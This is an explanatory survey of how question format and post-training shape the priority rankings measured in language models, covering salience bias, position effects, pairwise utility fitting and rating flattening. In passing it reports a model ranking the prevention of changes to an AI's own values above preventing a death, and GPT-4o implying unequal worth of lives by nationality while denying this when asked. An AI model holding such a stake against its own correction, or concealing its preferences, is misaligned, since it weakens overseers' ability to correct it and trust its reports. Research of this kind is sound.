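# How question format and post-training change the priorities measured in language models

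## What a priority ranking is and how attention can distort it

A priority ranking orders problems, causes or outcomes by importance. Governments and charities use such rankings to decide where money should go. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces one when asked which problems matter most, and researchers can infer one from its answers even when it doesn't write out a list. This ranking can depend on how researchers phrase the question and how the developer trained the model. It can follow each problem's magnitude, meaning its measured size, such as deaths per year, or its salience, meaning how much people discuss it, as measured by mentions in text, news coverage or page views.

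Heart disease and terrorism in the United States show how much magnitude and salience can differ. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared fifteen causes of death in 2023 with the coverage each received in three large news outlets. Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths, roughly 680,000 people, while terrorism killed 16 people. In the New York Times, heart disease received 2.8% of the coverage. Terrorism received over 18,000 times its share of deaths, which works out to about 12% of the coverage. Terrorism therefore ranks last by magnitude but well above heart disease, the leading cause of death, by salience.

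| Cause of death | Share of deaths | Rank by deaths | Share of New York Times coverage | Rank by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 1 | 2.8% | 5 |
| Cancer | 27% | 2 | 4.1% | 4 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 3 | 9.7% | 3 |
| Homicide | under 1% | 4 | 43 times its share of deaths | 1 |
| Terrorism | 16 deaths | 5 | about 12% | 2 |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here the differences are 4, 2, 0, 3 and 3, their squares add up to 38, and the correlation is −0.9. This example uses only five of the fifteen causes to illustrate the formula, not to estimate how badly coverage tracks deaths in general.

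In *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, the methods note behind the comparison, Acisu (2025) explains that the terrorism count includes articles on terrorism in conflicts, whereas the deaths are American ones. This mismatch inflates the ratio for terrorism. The broad pattern does not depend on the choice of newspapers, since a rerun on more than 200 US news sources gave similar shares.

### Four ways to ask

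The form in which a researcher puts the question is its format. Four formats recur in this field:

- In a pairwise comparison the model picks one of two items, and the researcher combines many such picks into a ranking. "Which is the more important problem to solve, heart disease or terrorism? Name one."
- In a Likert rating the model gives an item a grade on a short fixed scale. "How important a problem is heart disease, from 1 (least) to 5 (most)? Reply with the number alone."
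- In a budget allocation the model divides a fixed sum. "Divide $10,000 among heart disease, cancer, accidents, homicide and terrorism according to their importance."
- In open-ended listing the model names the items itself. "What are the five most important problems facing the United States?"

The rating and budget prompts are modeled on *FairFund-Bench* (2026), in which models grade requests for aid from 1 to 5, rank them, or divide $10,000 among them. Answers to different prompt formats carry different amounts of information. For example, grading fifteen causes on a five-point scale must produce ties, and an open-ended list gives no rank to problems the model leaves out.

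People's rankings can shift with the question too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. The study offers salience as one possible reason. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

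### A test for the pull of salience

To separate magnitude from salience, a researcher can fit an equation to the scores that a model gives to many items:

score = a + b × log(magnitude) + c × log(mentions)

The score is an average grade, a sum of money, or the share of comparisons an item wins, depending on the question format. The constant a sets the general level, b measures how strongly the score depends on magnitude, and c measures how strongly it depends on salience. With base-10 logarithms, c is how much the score rises when mentions increase tenfold and magnitude stays the same. The logarithms keep a few very large values from dominating the fit, which matters when deaths range from 16 to 680,000. A ranking is salience-driven if c is clearly above zero, meaning that the ranking still follows salience when magnitude is held fixed.

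This only works if size and fame don't rise and fall together across the items. If mentions were always proportional to deaths, so that mentions = k × magnitude, the equation would become score = (a + c log k) + (b + c) × log(magnitude). We could then estimate the sum b + c but not b and c separately, so we couldn't distinguish a model that tracked deaths from one that tracked headlines. A weaker correlation still makes the estimate of c less precise. Relative to uncorrelated items, its standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two logarithms. That factor is 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 7.1 at r = 0.99.

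The size of the disagreement also matters, which makes the opening example a poor test. Heart disease kills about 43,000 times as many Americans as terrorism, while terrorism gets only about four times as much coverage. Under the equation, terrorism ranks above heart disease only if c is more than seven times b, so a model could give salience a lot of weight and still put heart disease first.

The ranking of homicide and suicide is far more sensitive to attention. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide in the United States in the early 1970s, yet a local newspaper in Oregon reported it 9.6 times as often. In the equation, homicide ranks above suicide once c exceeds about an eighth of b.

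Experimenters can build the disagreement into their materials. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) did this with questions about which of two entities has the larger numerical value. In its balanced set of pairs, the larger entity was the more popular one in exactly half the cases and came first in the prompt in exactly half. Each feature could vary while the others stayed balanced, so a model that simply chose the more popular entity would not appear to know the numbers.

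A positive c does not by itself show a mistake. Someone may rank terrorism higher than its death toll alone would justify because it is deliberate or because a single attack can start a war, and the same features attract reporters. Unless the researcher adds terms for these features, c will include their effect. Questions of fact, such as which cause kills more people, avoid this problem because they have right answers, but they measure beliefs about a problem's size, not its importance.

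### Position and familiarity

Position bias is a language model's tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. It can distort a ranking in any format that supplies the options. A researcher can detect it by asking the same question with the options in both orders, and can cancel much of it by averaging the two answers.

Familiarity bias is a tendency to favour items or wording that appeared often in a model's training data. Averaging results over different item orders does not remove it, because an item is equally familiar in any position. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examined a form of this bias in 22 models, using multiple-choice questions. It gave each option a popularity score between 0 and 1 based on Wikipedia data, and one of its measures was the average popularity of the chosen options minus that of the correct ones.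 A positive gap means that the model's choices were, on average, more popular than the correct answers.

A priority ranking has no answer key, so nobody can compute that gap for it. The regression therefore needs an outside measure of magnitude. Wikipedia is also a stand-in for what the model has read. For a few open models, researchers can count how often an item appears in the training text itself. This count is called pretraining exposure.

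### Why rankings might follow the news

Language models learn partly from news, and the amount of coverage different dangers receive is a poor guide to how many people they kill. Isch, in a study summarised by the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 articles published by major US outlets between 1999 and 2020 for 14 mortality risks. Heart disease received one article for every 323 deaths. Our World in Data explains this low coverage by noting that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day.

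Among events of one kind, coverage rises with deaths. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matched 27,441 articles in English, Spanish and French to 470 natural disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. The number of deaths and the wealth of the country were among the strongest correlates of coverage. Wealth can outweigh a large difference in deaths. The paper cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa may need 40 times the death toll of one in Eastern Europe to get equal time on US television news. A list of items to rank that contained only floods and earthquakes would have fewer mismatches between size and fame than one that mixed disasters with chronic disease.

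Textbooks overstate how certain it is that skewed coverage skews human judgement. The usual evidence is the 1978 study, in which Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it.

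Another 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. Their average estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale, so the true figures explained most of the variation. The researchers then fitted a curve linking estimates to true frequencies and measured how far each cause lay above or below it. Of eight predictors, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated best with these deviations, at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other. In a later experiment, warning people about publicity and vividness did not help. People who received the warning improved on 53.8% of earlier answers, compared with 52.4% for people who did not.

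Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed those data and two later replications, from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the 1978 data. Pachur also ran a human version of the salience test, which checked whether a cause's rank in the media predicted its rank in people's judgements when its actual rank was held fixed. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no link between media rank and judged rank by about six to one. Deaths within people's own social circles predicted their judgements much better, and Pachur suggests that people discount what they know only from the media.

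A language model has no friends or relatives to consult, so it lacks the source people seem to rely on. But its training text includes mortality tables and medical journals as well as news, which could bring its ranking closer to one based on magnitude. The human findings therefore make it plausible that salience drives a model's ranking, but they don't establish it.

There is better evidence that attention affects what models know. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models open-ended questions about named entities and counted an entity as recognized only if the model stated a specific, correct fact that the prompt had not revealed. For 258 news events, recognition was more closely related to the peak of public attention than to its duration. A model that knows about an event does not necessarily rank it as important.

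### Base models and post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text from the internet and books. Post-training, the set of later stages that turn it into an assistant, also influences its answers. An instruction-tuned model is one that has been through these stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models rank alternative answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's rankings. Developers combine these stages in various ways.

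Each of these stages can change a priority ranking. Example answers may stress global health, for instance, or raters may prefer a balanced list to a blunt one. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) suggest that human biases likely enter models through human-written training data, instructions and feedback. They tested 20 models for 30 such biases and found every bias in at least some of them. They did not compare models before and after post-training, so their results can't show which stage a bias came from.

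### The nearest thing to a direct test

Searches of arXiv and the open web found no study that compares a language model's ranking of world problems, or of causes of death, with both how much coverage each one gets and how large it is. Medical journals may contain one. The closest work found, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), is about forecasts of armed conflict. It divided the number of English-language news articles by the number of recorded conflict events in 22 conflict zones between 2020 and 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many.

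Adding the missing counts of conflict events to the prompt made forecasts for the under-covered zones worse. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.168 on those zones on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, far below a simple statistical model. A model may therefore not use magnitude properly even when it has the figures, though newer models may do better. The result does not show whether a model would also rank Myanmar's war as less important than a war with more coverage, since a model can forecast poorly because it knows little about a country, without judging that country a low priority.

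Most of the materials for a direct test already exist. The 1978 study published death rates and newspaper counts for all 41 causes, and a researcher could put updated versions of both into the equation, once for each question format. The test would also need new items alongside the original list, because a model's training data may have included the study's results and taught it which answers count as mistakes.

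## Pairwise comparisons: building a ranking from forced choices

In a pairwise comparison, the model must choose between two options, so it can't rate everything as important and doesn't have to apply a rating scale consistently across questions. But each answer carries little information, so researchers need many answers and a rule for turning them into a ranking. Much of the pairwise-comparison work on language models copies, extends or disputes the procedure in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025).

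The study used 500 short descriptions of possible events and asked 23 models to choose between them, two at a time. Some of the events concern world problems, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Many others do not, such as the model receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The study also asked which event the models preferred, not which was more important. It therefore ranked something broader than world problems, but the same steps would work on a list of problems.

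### From choices to scores

The model is shown two outcomes, labeled A and B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It must reply with a single letter, which makes this a forced choice because the model cannot answer that the two are equal. A model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs, so Mazeika and colleagues usually ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the outcomes so that each appeared as both A and B.

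Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and collecting twenty answers for each would take almost 2.5 million questions per model. The researchers therefore asked about only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection and fitted provisional scores, then added pairs of outcomes that had close scores and few comparisons so far. Asking about two outcomes with very different scores would mostly confirm the answer already expected from those scores.

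The scores come from a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes that the value, or utility, of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment wins. The chance that x beats y is then

P(x beats y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 76%. If y's standard deviation is 2 instead, the same difference gives only 67%, because y's utility swings more widely. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best fit the choices, and the order of the means is the ranking.

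Only differences between means enter the formula. Adding 5 to every μ would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

Many other studies use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a single score, θ, and no standard deviation. The chance that x beats y is 1 / (1 + e^−(θx − θy)), an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. If x scores 1 point higher than y, it has a 73% chance of winning. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model often produce similar rankings, but Thurstone's can also represent unusually wide variation in the answers about an item.

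### Showing each pair in both orders

Suppose the probability that a model chooses an item is a logistic function of that item's utility minus the other's, with 1.5 added to the difference when the item comes first and subtracted when it comes second. The table shows this probability for the higher-utility item when the utility gap is small and when it is large.

| Utility gap | Chance in first place | Chance in second place | Average of the two | Chance without position bias |
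|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

When the gap is small, position almost entirely determines the answer. A researcher who always showed the better item second would conclude that it was much worse. The average over both orders is 0.53, which correctly ranks the better item higher. The average stays above 0.5 for any positive gap as long as the bias is equally strong for every pair, because the average is exactly 0.5 when the gap is zero and rises as the gap grows.

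Averaging keeps the ranking but shrinks the differences. Converting the averages back into gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.2 (40% smaller) and 1.37 instead of 2 (32% smaller), so the ratio between the gaps also changes.

Small gaps are also hard to detect. With ten answers in each order, the average for the smaller gap has a standard error of about 0.09, three times its distance from one half. Directly comparing two items this close can't separate them, so their order in the ranking depends heavily on how each compares with the other items.

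Mazeika and colleagues interpret these order effects as expressions of indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders, so its choice changed when the options were swapped. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and chose the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

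However, an ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern. In the worked example, position outweighs utility only when the utility gap is below 1.5. The car example therefore can't show whether answering A signals indifference or reflects a bias that only matters when little else separates the options. The ranking is the same either way, because averaging treats both as a near-tie.

### Coherence and the exchange rate between lives

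A set of choices contains a cycle if the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No ranking can satisfy all three preferences. If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the share of cyclic triples fell as models became more capable, and dropped below 1% in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models, and different large models had increasingly similar utilities. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

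The consistency has held up in newer models and on narrower lists. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone's model to seven language models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and list.

The most widely disputed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues asked about various numbers of lives, N, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

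U(N) = s × ln(N) + t

The slope s measures how fast utility rises with the number of lives, and t sets the level for the country. Two outcomes have equal worth when their utilities match, so if countries 1 and 2 have the same slope, one life in country 1 is worth e^((t₁ − t₂)/s) lives in country 2.

By this calculation, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. In a similar calculation for religions, one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

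These rates depend on both the utility gap between the countries and s, which measures how strongly utility responds to the number of lives. A rate of ten to one means that changing the country moves utility as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. If s were half as large and the gap stayed the same, the rate would be a hundred to one. An extreme rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives. A weak response would itself matter for priority rankings, because it would mean that the choices depend little on magnitude.

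### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice yields a winner even when the model has no preference, so the hierarchy of countries might be a product of the format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with GPT-4o and the 11 countries from the original analysis. They paired every country with every other, in both directions, and had the model mark its preference on a scale. A hierarchy appeared when the scale had four steps and no midpoint. On a five-step scale whose middle step meant "no preference", GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

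Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method of asking largely constructs the answers. The result does show that we can't treat the forced ranking as a view the model would express when free to call lives equal. But indifference alone doesn't explain the ranking, because a model that answered at random, or always picked the option in the same position, would give every country roughly the same average. Something else influenced the forced choices. The experiment can't show whether that influence was too weak to affect the freer answers or whether post-training had taught GPT-4o to give the egalitarian answer whenever one was available.

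Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values should take priority when they conflict, and also let them answer that both deserve equal weight or that it depends. The 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, came from a list that Chiu and colleagues compiled in 2025 from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. Models gave one of the two neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions. A forced choice would have required them to pick a value on those questions too.

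That range may not apply to comparisons of world problems. "It depends" is a sensible reply to an abstract conflict between privacy and truthfulness, but whether malaria or road accidents is the more important problem depends less on context.

Mahajan and colleagues then compared the stated ranking of values with a second one from concrete choices. They gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions, and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses for its players. The agreement between the two rankings depended on where they allowed neutral answers:

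- With forced choices on both sides, agreement varied greatly between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2.
- With neutral answers allowed only in the abstract questions, agreement rose for most models. Llama's correlation reached about 0.7.
- With neutral answers allowed on both sides, the correlation fell to near zero, or below it, for many models.

The rise suggests that forced answers mix firm priorities with near-ties, and that the near-ties obscure the agreement. The collapse is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before ranking to avoid widespread ties. This leaves few answers to rank for a model that is usually neutral. The abstract questions compare 16 values in 120 pairs, each asked in two orders and five wordings, which gives 1,200 answers per model. If 95% of a model's answers are neutral, 60 remain, or one for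 every two pairs. The same model's dilemma ranking can rest on just as little data.

Discarding neutral answers can also change which item ranks first. Each value appears in 150 of the abstract questions. Suppose creativity gets a decisive answer in only two and wins both, while truthfulness gets a decisive answer in 100 and wins 80. Creativity leads 100% to 80% by share of decisive answers won, but truthfulness leads 70% to 51% if each neutral answer counts as half a win. A low correlation between two such rankings may therefore reflect the treatment of neutral answers more than the model's priorities. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

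### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the prompt. They translated it, misspelled it, renamed the options and placed it after long stretches of unrelated code, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. None of these changes gave the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task.

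Across 50 outcomes, the rankings from different tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.96. When a list mixes very different outcomes, the correlation can be close to 1 even if many outcomes change places. For example, if 48 items are in six groups of eight, with everything in one group ranked above everything in the next, reversing the order inside all six groups still gives a rank correlation of about 0.95.

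Trhlik and colleagues found less stability within groups. For deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions, the correlation between tasks averaged 0.88, but it fell to 0.42 for the least correlated pair of tasks in Qwen3 30B. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when there was no task.

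Of the six groups, world events, which included nuclear war, mass extinction and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, were the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.96. This group is also the closest to a list of world problems. Trhlik and colleagues attribute its stability to its extreme outcomes, so a ranking of problems more similar in scale might be less stable.

The distances between outcomes were less stable than their order. For the median pair, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in the task where it was highest as in the task where it was lowest. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero because such ratios need a zero point. The factor of 2.47 doesn't apply directly to the ten American lives in *Utility Engineering*, because it compares ratios of utilities and not numbers of lives. It does show that an exchange rate measured in one setting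 is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### One ordering or several

Thurstone's model treats inconsistent answers as noise around one ordering, but a mixture of several orderings can also produce inconsistent answers. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random each time it answers: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of the answers. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

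Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven open-weight models. The models compared items from four lists of 50: jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The researchers varied the wording, showed each pair in both orders, and labeled the options with random letters.

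Chawla and colleagues tested the models against a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

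Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with random noise can explain the choices, and they count the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* among those they rule out. This conclusion goes too far, because the rule holds when the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation. For example, if three items have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the first beats the second 92% of the time and the second beats the third 63% of the time. The first beats the third only 74% of the time, which breaks the rule because 74% is less than 92%. A single ordering still can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because in any pair the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

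Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to the choices. In this mixture, each answer is a noisy choice based on one of several orderings, and each ordering has a fixed probability of being used. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The single-ordering models in this comparison were all Bradley–Terry models, so it doesn't show whether the mixture would also beat Thurstone's model with separate standard deviations.

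The number of orderings needed varied widely. On the car dilemmas, one was enough for Gemma 4 31B, which consistently protected children and pregnant women. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9, close to the researchers' limit of five, but in simulations their method was reliable only up to four. One ordering, which protected the vulnerable, accounted for 59% of the human answers, and another, which protected people of high status, accounted for 26%.

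Several orderings can reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, 41st among the 50 cities in its dominant ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. A list of world problems could suffer from both kinds of disagreement. A model might rank problems by current deaths in some answers and by future risk in others, or it might use inconsistent estimates of those deaths. In either case, the combined ranking could match none of the underlying orderings.

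### Consistent answers to arbitrary questions

If forced choices can turn weak tendencies into a ranking, they should do so even when nothing is at stake. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They used 50 wordings of the question, such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and showed each pair in both orders, which made 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item.

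The five models in the main comparison had clear preferences. The higher number in a pair won 70% to 79% of the time. Names more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, while those more common in 1960 won 34% to 42%. Names that began with a vowel usually won, and in some models names with soft sounds, like those in "bouba", usually won too. Position had a large effect in one case, with Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing whichever baby name came first 82% of the time.

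How common a name was in the census as a whole made almost no difference to the results for names, so familiarity alone doesn't explain them. But this is a weak test of whether models favour what they have read about often, because the list contained only the hundred most common names for each sex, all of them familiar.

Small changes of wording strengthened, weakened or reversed some of these preferences. When asked "which one would you put first?", the model mostly sorted names and cities alphabetically and numbers numerically. Blumer and colleagues estimated the share of choices one would have to reverse to make all the answers fit a single order. For numbers, this share was 0.2% with the "put first" wording and about a third when the question asked which number the model would "personally fancy".

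The model thus gave its most consistent answers when the wording led it to treat the task as a sorting exercise. Consistency shows only that the choices follow some order, and a model that chose alphabetically would be as consistent as one that chose on moral grounds. The broad order in *Utility Engineering* puts saving lives above receiving money, which is hard to explain by a rule as trivial as alphabetical order. When items differ less, an irrelevant feature could decide the choices and still produce few cycles.

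Averaging over many wordings reduces the influence of any one of them, much as averaging over display order reduces position bias. This works only if the wordings all mean the same thing. For world problems, "Which is more important?", "Which is more urgent?" and "Which would you put first?" could each produce a consistent but different ranking, and the average would not exactly measure importance, urgency or priority.

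A consistent ranking also doesn't show that a model will act on it. After fitting the models' utilities, Zhou and Ackerman had them write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate texts from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was one the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the tasks left room for improvement.

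That result is evidence against treating the rankings as motives. It is weaker evidence about whether the rankings predict a model's advice, which is what most people who ask about world problems want. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models' measured preferences predicted which donations the models recommended.

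## Likert and numerical ratings: items graded alone or together

Ratings need only one answer per item, far fewer than pairwise comparisons require, and they let a model rate two problems as equally important. But they can lose the order among similar items, especially when most of them score near the top of the scale.

Suppose a model's answers reflect an underlying judgement of how important each of five problems is, and the prompt asks for whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. The scores below are invented.

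| Problem | Underlying judgement | Rating | Rating if every judgement were 0.15 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Air pollution | 9.4 | 9 | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 9.3 | 9 | 9 |
| Road accidents | 8.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Homelessness | 8.4 | 8 | 9 |

Rounding turns the gap of 0.2 between malaria and air pollution into a whole point and erases the gap of 0.6 between nuclear war and road accidents. If every unrounded score were slightly higher, air pollution would tie with malaria instead of road accidents, even though the gaps between the unrounded scores would be the same.

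Repeating the question and averaging the answers gives a finer score only if the answers vary. A model that answers 9 in 60% of runs and 10 in the rest averages 9.4, but one that always answers 9 averages 9 no matter how many times it is asked. Ratings show a ceiling effect when so many items score at or near the top that the scale can't separate them.

### The same sums of money, rated alone and together

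A model can grade each item without seeing the others, or grade the whole list at once. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested how much this matters. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose a sum of money in a lottery, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They used 20 sums between £0.20 and £12, each as a gain and as a loss, and collected the ratings in three ways:

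- Alone: each prompt contained one outcome and no record of any other.
- With earlier ratings in view: the model still rated one outcome at a time, but the prompt included its previous answers.
- Together: one prompt listed all 40 outcomes, and the model returned 40 ratings.

Nine post-trained models rated the outcomes alone. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also rated them in the other two ways, with 30 runs for each. Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve to the ratings, separately for gains and losses:

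rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the rating for £1, with a minus sign for losses, and ρ measures how the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, while if ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly affects it. The last column of the table follows from the value of ρ for gains.

| Model | How it rated the sums | ρ for gains | ρ for losses | Effect of a gain ten times as large |
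|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | Rating × 1.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | Rating × 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Together | 0.98 | 0.98 | Rating × 9.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | Rating × 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | Rating × 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Together | 0.96 | 0.87 | Rating × 9.1 |

All nine models gave flattened ratings when they saw one sum at a time, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. GPT-5 nano and Kimi showed the same pattern when asked about a stock rising or falling by some percentage. Their exponents were 0.26–0.43 when they rated each change alone, 0.52–0.68 when they could see earlier ratings, and 0.98–0.99 when they rated the changes together.

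A ceiling effect explains some of the flattening. GPT-4o mini's fitted curve gives a gain of 20 pence about 46 points out of 50, so larger gains can hardly be rated any higher. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve rises only from about 24 points for 20 pence to 27 for £12, which leaves nearly half of the positive scale unused. Its ratings depended on whether it had won and hardly at all on how much.

Flat ratings don't show that a model can't tell the amounts apart. When these models had to choose between a gamble and a sure option, five of the nine, including GPT-5 nano and Kimi, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower.

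Grading the sums together may have worked partly because models could calculate their ratings from the amounts. Kimi's fitted curve for gains reaches 50 points at £12, the largest sum on the list, as if the model had put that sum at the top of the scale and rated the others in proportion. Marks and Vollberg checked for ratings that merely repeated the amount, and their conclusions held after they removed all suspect answers. However, this check wouldn't detect a model that multiplied each amount by four.

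The prompt with all 40 outcomes also differed from the others in its answer format, since the model had to write a list. But the ratings also became straighter when the model kept the one-at-a-time format and could see its earlier answers. Individual runs varied widely, however, from ratings proportional to the amounts to ratings that were almost flat.

Rating outcomes alone or together also changed how gains compared with losses. When outcomes were rated alone, eight of the nine models gave a £1 gain a stronger rating than a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi rated the outcomes together, this difference disappeared or slightly reversed. Separate ratings might therefore exaggerate the importance of good events in a list that includes both cures and disasters.

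A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also gave flattened ratings, with an exponent of about 0.07, so post-training can't be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because it comes from an earlier set of prompts, which they couldn't rerun after the provider withdrew the model.

### What flattening would do to a priority ranking

The experiment measured reported feelings about small sums of money, and nobody knows whether ratings of importance behave the same way. If they did, GPT-5 nano's exponent for gains rated alone would give a problem that killed a million people a year about three times the rating of one that killed a thousand. With its exponent for gains rated together, the ratio would be about 870.

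Flattening alone still leaves the larger problem with the higher score, but it makes the differences small enough for rounding to erase or other influences to outweigh. In the regression of scores on magnitude and mentions, flatter ratings mean a smaller coefficient b on magnitude, so the same salience effect, c, would reverse more pairs.

Proportional ratings have a different weakness, which is that they separate large problems but tie small ones. Suppose a model rates the five American causes of death from the start together, on a scale from 0 to 10, with heart disease at 10 and the rest in proportion to deaths. Cancer gets 9, accidents get 3, and homicide and terrorism both round to 0. The ratings would also depend on what else was on the list. Adding a problem ten times as large as heart disease would push heart disease and cancer down to 1 and accidents to 0.

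The money prompts stated every amount. If a prompt only names malaria and terrorism, the model has to recall or estimate how large each problem is, and grading them together can't correct a wrong estimate.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

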